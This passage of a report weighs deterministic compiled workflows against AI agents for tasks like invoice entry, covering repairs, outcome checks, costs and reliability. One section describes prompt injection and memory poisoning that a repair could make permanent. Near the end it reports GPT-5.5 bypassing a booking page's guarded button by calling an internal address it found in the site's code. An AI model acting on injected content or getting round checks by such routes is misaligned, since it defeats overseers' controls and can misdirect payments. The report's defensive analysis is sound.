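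If the program requires an exact match, the executor stops and the supervising model looks for a replacement. The text similarity measure from the earlier Save button example gives "Submit and pay" a score of 0.43 and "Send for approval" only 0.06. A model that receives only the old selector and the new page might also choose "Submit and pay". It is more likely to choose correctly if the program also stores the purpose of the step, "send the invoice to a manager for approval".

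The wrong repair changes one line:

```
- {"do": "click", "role": "button", "name": "Submit"}
+ {"do": "click", "role": "button", "name": "Submit and pay"}
```

A rule that favours small edits would allow this repair. If both buttons also bring up the message "Invoice submitted", only the last two tests below can distinguish them.

| Test | "Submit and pay" | "Send for approval" |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one enabled button matches | Pass | Pass |
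| The program reaches its last step | Pass | Pass |
| The page shows "Invoice submitted" | Pass | Pass |
| The invoice's status is "Awaiting approval" | Fail | Pass |
| The accounts contain no new payment | Fail | Pass |

The last two are outcome checks. Someone who understands the task has to write them before the repair, so the supervising model can't adapt them to fit the button it chose. None of Chundru's three triggers would catch this error, because the program finds its control, finishes without interruption and returns output in the expected form.

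On the live accounts, the outcome checks would fail only after the money had left. The first trial should therefore use a copy of the accounts or a dummy supplier, as with a new program. The copy must be disconnected from the bank and run the new version of the software, since the old version still has the Submit button. If the trial uses a dummy supplier, the company should own that supplier's bank account and keep the invoice to $1. The wrong repair then only moves a dollar between the company's own accounts before the test rejects it.

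Some effects of a repair may not show up in a trial, so a person should approve repairs to steps that pay, send or delete something. To judge the repair, the approver needs to see the old and new labels, a screenshot that includes the other buttons, and the result of the trial, not just a message such as "selector updated". A repair to the renamed Amount field could go ahead without approval if the outcome checks confirm that the correct amount was saved.

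The company can limit the damage further by running the approved version on one live invoice and checking the result before continuing. At 200 invoices a month, or about ten per working day, a version that clicks the wrong button would pay 50 unapproved invoices in a week. If each were for $500, the total would be $25,000. Pausing after the first invoice would limit the total to $500.

If an error gets through anyway, the company can roll back to the previous version of the program. This stops further wrong payments but doesn't recall those already made. The old version still looks for "Submit", so it will stop on the new page, and the clerk has to submit invoices by hand until someone approves a correct repair. The log should record which version handled each invoice so the company can find the ones it needs to check.

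### Repairs in versioned workflows

*SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) builds versions and rollback into the system. Each step has a purpose, written instructions, checks before and after it, and sometimes code. If the code fails its checks, a model carries out that step by following the instructions, and the rest of the workflow can still run as code. A repair made during a run remains temporary until it passes separate tests. If a step needs too many repairs, the system removes its code and the model carries out the step from then on.

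In tests on WebArena tasks, SKILL.nb recovered from 72.9% of failures, with a regression rate of 4.2% (a regression is an update that breaks something that used to work). Two systems that store their experience as text recovered from 63.0% and 58.0%, with regression rates of 15.0% and 17.0%. These failures followed changes in the wording of requests and in the starting page, while the websites stayed the same. On a harder set of tasks, removing SKILL.nb's checks raised its regression rate from 3.3% to 18.6%.

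El Hattami and colleagues also tested a real update by letting each system learn on GitLab 15 and then running it on GitLab 18 with the material it had stored. SKILL.nb completed 111 of 180 tasks, compared with 110 when it started afresh on the new version. The other two systems fell from 90 to 70 and from 88 to 62. The old workflows therefore made almost no difference to SKILL.nb's success rate. The experiment shows that a model can take over broken steps during a run. It doesn't show whether a stored repair keeps working on later runs, because the researchers discarded anything the systems learned on GitLab 18.

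No repair made in advance can deal with every interruption. In *SkillShift-Bench*, Chen, Zhou and Li (2026) tested four methods of reusing learned procedures on GitLab, an online shop's administration pages and WordPress. Average success was 41.0% on unaltered pages, 35.2% when they changed the layout and page code, and 18.7% when they added pop-ups that blocked clicks. They note that a repair to a stored script can't anticipate such pop-ups. The executor needs a general way to handle them, such as letting an agent take over for that run. There is no reason to store a change for a pop-up that appears only once.

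### Manipulation that a repair makes permanent

A prompt injection on an untrusted page might affect one invoice in a single agent run, but during a repair it can influence the stored program and so affect every later invoice. The executor repeats the stored step each time without a model checking it again. The injected text may be gone from the page by then, in which case inspecting the page would not reveal the problem.

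Baya is protected by finishing its program before it reads any text from the site. Repairing the program also removes this protection, because a supervising model has to read the changed page before it writes the repair.

*From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026) explains that a single harmful entry in an agent's memory can influence many later tasks. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes how such harm can build up in stored procedures. If an agent saves a procedure without inspection, a harmful step that raises no error looks valid, and later revisions build on it.

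*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how often harmful content survives in agents' memories. In one invoice example, a supplier's document contains a payment instruction that is valid only until June 30. The agent stores the instruction without the date, and in July it sends a payment to an obsolete account. Across 310 cases and 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model, the harmful content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases and caused the harmful result in 50.3%. When asked to clean up, the agents removed the content without losing anything useful in 56.1% of the affected cases.

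These agents stored mostly text, and the researchers assumed that the harmful content had already reached the agents, so the rates don't apply to repairs of compiled workflows. Models also differ in how much they trust stored material. *AgentCanary* (2026) reports that most of the agents it tested examined stored material less carefully than new input, but Claude Opus 4.6 was much more resistant.

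Restricting what the supervising model can read and change during a repair reduces the danger. If a button is missing, the model could receive only the roles and labels of the controls, without invoice notes or other text from outsiders. Code could let it replace the selector but reject any change to the supplier, the bank account, the amount or the order of the steps. The model could still choose "Submit and pay", so the outcome checks and human approval are still necessary. If a harmful repair gets through, the company can restore the version that preceded it, but must also review any later repairs that built on it.

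## When a deterministic layer is worth its cost

Building, reviewing and repairing a compiled workflow all cost money. A task that comes up five times a year is cheaper to leave to an agent or a person. Compiling will usually save money when a clerk enters 200 invoices a month through a form that rarely changes. Most tasks fall between these two cases, and a company can estimate whether compiling them would save money.

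### The break-even point

Let *a* be the cost of one agent run and *r* the cost of one run of the compiled workflow. Producing the workflow costs *C*, which includes the time of whoever reviews it, and each of *U* repairs costs *h*. After *N* runs, the agent has cost *N* · *a* and the workflow has cost *C* + *U* · *h* + *N* · *r*. If *a* is greater than *r*, the workflow is cheaper once

*N* > (*C* + *U* · *h*) / (*a* − *r*)

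García-Carrasco and colleagues use the same rule without the repair term. Their *C* was only 6 to 13 cents per kind of task because it included no human review. They note that *r* is already so small that reducing it further would barely change the break-even point. Chundru's cost model also counts a single compilation and no repairs.

Suppose an agent run on the invoice form costs $0.40, the per-task cost of Claude Code in the ActionEngine experiment. The other figures are assumptions: $0.02 for a compiled run, $60 to build and review the program, and $20 for each repair, mostly for staff time. The clerk enters 2,400 invoices a year.

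| How often the program breaks | Building and repairs in the first year | Runs needed | Result after 2,400 invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a year | $100 | 264 | $812 saved |
| 3.4 times a year | $128 | 337 | $784 saved |
| Every week | $1,100 | 2,895 | $188 lost |

The middle row uses the rate at which Zhang and colleagues' browser tests broke. Its result barely differs from the first row's, so a company needs only a rough idea of whether redesigns will break the program a few times a year or every week.

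Repairs continue for as long as the program is in use, so waiting longer doesn't always help. If *v* is the number of runs per month and *u* the number of repairs per month, the program can only recover its cost if

*v* · (*a* − *r*) > *u* · *h*

With weekly repairs, the clerk's program saves $76 a month but costs about $87 a month to maintain, so it never recovers the initial $60. With ten invoices a month and two repairs a year, it saves $3.80 a month and costs $3.33 a month to maintain, so recovering the $60 would take almost 11 years.

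The price of an agent run matters just as much. *Deterministic AI* (Shteremberg, 2026) reports that a general-purpose agent using Claude Opus cost $6.26 to run on a task of finding sales leads, while a compiled version cost $0.063. Shteremberg writes for Airtop, which sells compiled agents and chose the benchmark. At those prices, even the program that breaks every week would pay for itself after 178 runs. If the price of an agent run fell to $0.10, the program that breaks twice a year would need about 1,250 runs.

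### Adding the cost of mistakes

A wrong payment can cost far more than any of these runs. Suppose a share *q* of agent runs includes a harmful wrong action, and each one costs *L* on average to put right. The true cost of an agent run is then *a* + *q* · *L*, and mistakes cost more than running the agent if

*q* > *a* / *L*

If a wrong payment costs $200, the threshold is an error rate of 0.2%, or one run in 500. At that rate, mistakes add an average of $0.40 to the cost of each run. A compiled program that made no mistakes would save $0.78 per run instead of $0.38, and the program that breaks every week would pay for itself after 1,411 runs, well within the year. If a mistake costs only $1, such as filing a newsletter in the wrong folder, the same error rate adds a fifth of a cent per run, too little to affect the choice.

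It is hard to measure *q* when harmful mistakes are rare. An agent that makes none in 300 trial runs could still make them in about 1% of runs. If each mistake costs $200, that would add an average of $2 per run, five times the cost of the run itself.

### When the program itself is wrong

The calculation so far assumes that the compiled program is correct, which determinism does not guarantee. If the program assigns the wrong tax code and nobody notices until the annual accounts, all 2,400 invoices will be wrong, whereas an agent's mistakes are more likely to be scattered.

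Suppose each version of the program has a probability *w* of containing a harmful error that its tests miss, and that it runs *D* times before someone notices. The first program and its repairs make *U* + 1 versions, so the condition becomes

*N* > [*C* + *U* · *h* + (*U* + 1) · *w* · *D* · *L*] / (*a* + *q* · *L* − *r*)

A 1% chance of an error that goes unnoticed for a week (50 invoices), at $200 per mistake, adds an expected loss of $100 to each version. The program that breaks twice a year still pays for itself after 513 runs, but the one that breaks every week needs 8,206, because every repair could introduce an error. If someone spends a few minutes checking the first live invoice after each repair, *D* falls to 1 and the break-even point drops to 1,547 runs. With these numbers, whether compiling is worthwhile depends on that check.

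Checking one invoice can miss errors that affect only some invoices. A program that mishandles foreign currencies, for example, will pass if the first supplier is domestic. Partly wrong programs can also look nearly right. The alarm and song programs that García-Carrasco and colleagues compiled from a single trace failed most of their tasks but passed 59 and 54 of the 80 individual tests. Even a perfect trial leaves room for doubt, since the researchers calculate that 30 successes out of 30 are consistent with a true success rate of 90%.

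A deterministic layer's identical mistakes are easier to find, because one search of the log lists every invoice the faulty version handled, whereas after an agent's mistake someone may have to check every invoice.

Compiled steps can fail silently, so Shteremberg is too optimistic in arguing that compiling confines silent failures to the steps where a model still makes a judgment. A script that types 500 into a new Discount field and a program that clicks "Submit and pay" both follow fixed steps, and neither raises an error. Airtop's compiled steps also use a model to find buttons that have moved, and the model could silently pick the wrong one.

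### Review, logs and steps that always run

Reliability can also justify a deterministic layer, apart from any savings in running costs. In *The Control Layers of AI*, Dries Buytaert describes how Vivint used Salesforce's agents to send satisfaction surveys after customer service calls. The agents sometimes failed to send them, and nobody noticed for weeks. The task required a survey after every call, and ordinary code can send one each time without a model deciding whether to.

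Buytaert distinguishes two ways of combining models and code. In the "outside in" approach, a fixed workflow controls the process and calls a model for particular steps. In the "inside out" approach, the model controls the process and calls fixed tools for steps that require precision, as when a coding agent runs a compiler. He expects companies to use both, with fixed workflows on the outside wherever they have to account for each step. Buytaert isn't a neutral observer, since he founded Drupal, an open-source system for managing websites that has its own workflow module, and he argues that companies will prefer open-source workflow tools.

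The head of the RPA and AI centre at Enedis, which runs most of France's electricity distribution network, similarly argues in LeMagIT's *RPA ou agent IA* that most processes need a reliable, auditable and cheap sequence of steps rather than a system that decides its own next action. Enedis doesn't sell automation, but the head of its RPA centre has a professional stake in RPA.

The best production evidence comes from a system that handles tens of thousands of incidents a month on Microsoft's cloud network, described in *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026). An agent investigates each new kind of problem. After at least ten successful runs, 90% of them with the same sequence of actions, the system can fix the order of the steps and use the model only for interpretation. After at least 50 more successful runs and a human review, code can replace the model completely.

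Over eight months, the share of incidents handled without a model rose from zero to about 45%. The cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled. There was no comparison group, so cheaper models may explain part of the saving. Malik also works for Microsoft. The system works through commands and programming interfaces, so it doesn't have to handle buttons that move.

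Malik and Buytaert differ slightly on auditing. Buytaert considers systems run by a model harder to audit. Malik rates them as equally auditable because every run leaves a full record, but estimates that only about half of the agent's behaviour is reproducible, compared with all of the compiled code's. Malik's distinction between auditability and reproducibility seems right. A log only covers past runs, but a reviewer can also read a compiled program's steps before it processes the first invoice and later check that the log matches them.

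### Whether better models make the layer unnecessary

Many developers think that code built around a model soon becomes a burden. They often cite computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the argument that general methods with more computing power eventually beat hand-written human knowledge. On software company Nilenso's blog, Raykar (2025) argues that elaborate workflows helped weaker models but may now work against what newer ones have learned.

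Gregor Zunic, co-founder of Browser Use, which sells browsers and models for agents, makes the most forceful case against deterministic layers. In *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Frameworks*, he writes that "every abstraction is a liability" and counts verification layers among them. The company had built separate services to catch the different ways a browser tab can crash, and had to update each one as the browser changed. In *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Harnesses*, Zunic describes replacing all this with about 600 lines of code that the agent can edit. When the agent needed to upload a file and had no function for it, it wrote one and continued.

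This example is more compatible with compiling than it sounds, because the agent wrote a small program of its own when it stored the upload function for later use. Nobody reviewed the function first, and the developers discovered it only when they read the list of code changes. Skipping review may be fine for a file upload but not for a payment. Zunic also accepts that developers should add restrictions after giving the model as much freedom as possible. Browser Use itself sells a product that turns websites into functions other programs can call.

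Raykar recommends giving the model feedback from its environment instead of a fixed procedure. For an invoice, the most useful feedback would come from an outcome check. So as models improve, some fixed steps may become unnecessary long before fixed checks do.

General agents appear to be catching up with specialised systems. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, note that two years ago agents needed numbered overlays or separate models to click accurately, whereas today's models can write the coordinates themselves. They gave one agent four new kinds of task, such as navigating a simulated building and marking objects in videos, and changed only the software it operated. It placed between first and sixth in four research competitions. Its scores when using the screen were within four points of its scores when using a programming interface.

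Aggarwal and Welleck expect that a single general model will eventually operate both computers and robots. They work at Carnegie Mellon University and used models from Google, which supported the research with a grant. Their results are strong evidence of versatility but do not show how consistently the agent would succeed if it repeated the same task. The agent also relied on software they wrote for each competition, some of which contained specialised models.

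Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) takes the opposite view and calls the pursuit of larger models and more tokens "a dead end". It argues that large models are too slow and clumsy at simple clicks, so they waste effort working around the interface. Its main figure, that the best model fully completed 20.6% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks in July 2026, is out of date because Claude Fable 5.1 has since doubled it. Steelman Labs doesn't favour deterministic code either. It is developing a separate, fast model to handle the clicking, so it has a commercial reason to doubt that general models will suffice.

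Under the break-even formula, better models would weaken the case for compiling. If harmful mistakes fell from one run in 500 to one in 50,000, their expected cost would drop from $0.40 per run to less than half a cent. If runs also became cheaper, only frequent tasks would justify a compiled program on cost alone. A company might still want one for payments so that someone can review the exact steps in advance, which a better model wouldn't make possible.

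### Rare tasks and the work of upkeep

Many tasks don't recur often enough to justify a deterministic layer. García-Carrasco and colleagues could generate only 24 to 27 distinct instances of each kind of task, but the programs needed 31 to 50 runs to break even, so none would have done so if each instance had come up only once. Other tasks vary too much. ActionEngine, for example, did poorly on searches in which the next query depends on the last result. Even Shteremberg recommends an ordinary agent for one-off research or a task that a company will do only twice.

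This is a reason to compile selectively. In Malik's system, agents still handled about 25% of incidents after eight months, and fixed steps with a model for interpretation handled another 30%. The clerk could likewise use a compiled program for standard invoices and an agent or a person for disputed ones. However, something has to decide which invoices are standard, and a mistake there sends an unusual invoice through a program that wasn't written for it. García-Carrasco and colleagues leave this kind of routing to future work.

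The layer also needs maintenance, as Zunic's crash handlers did. Malik describes a program that failed when a firmware update changed the format of a command's output. The system gave the step back to a model and restored the fixed version after a series of successful runs. This limits the damage from a visible failure. Malik warns that the system can also promote a program based on too few cases, and such a program may fail without raising an error.

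Agents need upkeep too. In *Agents IA*, Levy (2026) reports that seven technology leaders recommend repeating acceptance tests whenever the underlying model changes. A fair comparison would add the cost of those tests to the agent's side of the formula. A compiled program that calls no model doesn't need them, unless the company wants a new model to write its repairs.

### Using a programming interface instead

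If an accounting package offers a "create invoice" function, a script or an agent can call it instead of finding the Save button. Reflex's *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs* compares calling functions with working from the screen on one office task. An agent using Claude Sonnet had to find a customer, accept all of that customer's pending reviews and mark an order as delivered. Working from the screen, it accepted one of four reviews and moved on, because the other three were further down the page.

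With 14 written instructions, the screen agent finished the task in all three runs. It averaged 53 steps, 17 minutes and about 551,000 input tokens, with a range of 407,000 to 751,000 tokens per run. Through the programming interface, the same model didn't need those instructions, took 20 seconds and used about 12,000 tokens. It made eight calls in each of five runs, so a clear interface made the agent much more repeatable without a compiled workflow. This is only an illustration, because it covers one task and few runs. Reflex also sells software that generates these interfaces.

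Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, ran a much larger comparison of 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications. The best screen agent completed 59.1% of tasks, and the best agent using commands completed 48.2%. The main problem was the commands, which could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions that the tests checked. After the researchers added the missing functions, success rose to 69.3%. They had used the tests to identify those functions, so this figure is closer to an upper limit than to what a company should expect.

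Programming interfaces work well where they cover the job, but many don't. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a choice between the precise meaning of a function call and the wider reach of a screen. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) finds that phone agents that use commands can't reach functions an app offers only on its screens. *ClawGUI* (2026) presents an agent that uses commands where possible and the screen otherwise. Reflex itself recommends the screen for software a company doesn't control, which would include the old accounting package that has only a form.

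Where a suitable function exists, it removes the need for selectors and much of the repair work, so *U* · *h* shrinks. It also makes access easier to restrict. According to The Decoder's report on a Microsoft Research comparison, a company can grant access one function at a time, whereas an agent that operates the screen can often reach everything on it. But a function will accept the wrong bank account just as a form will, so the amount and recipient still need checks.

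Agents sometimes find these interfaces without permission. Steelman Labs describes an OSWorld 2.0 task in which GPT-5.5 had to book a hotel suite. The model read the website's code, found the internal address the booking page used, and sent the reservation there directly. A guard that blocks only clicks on the Pay button would not stop a payment made this way.
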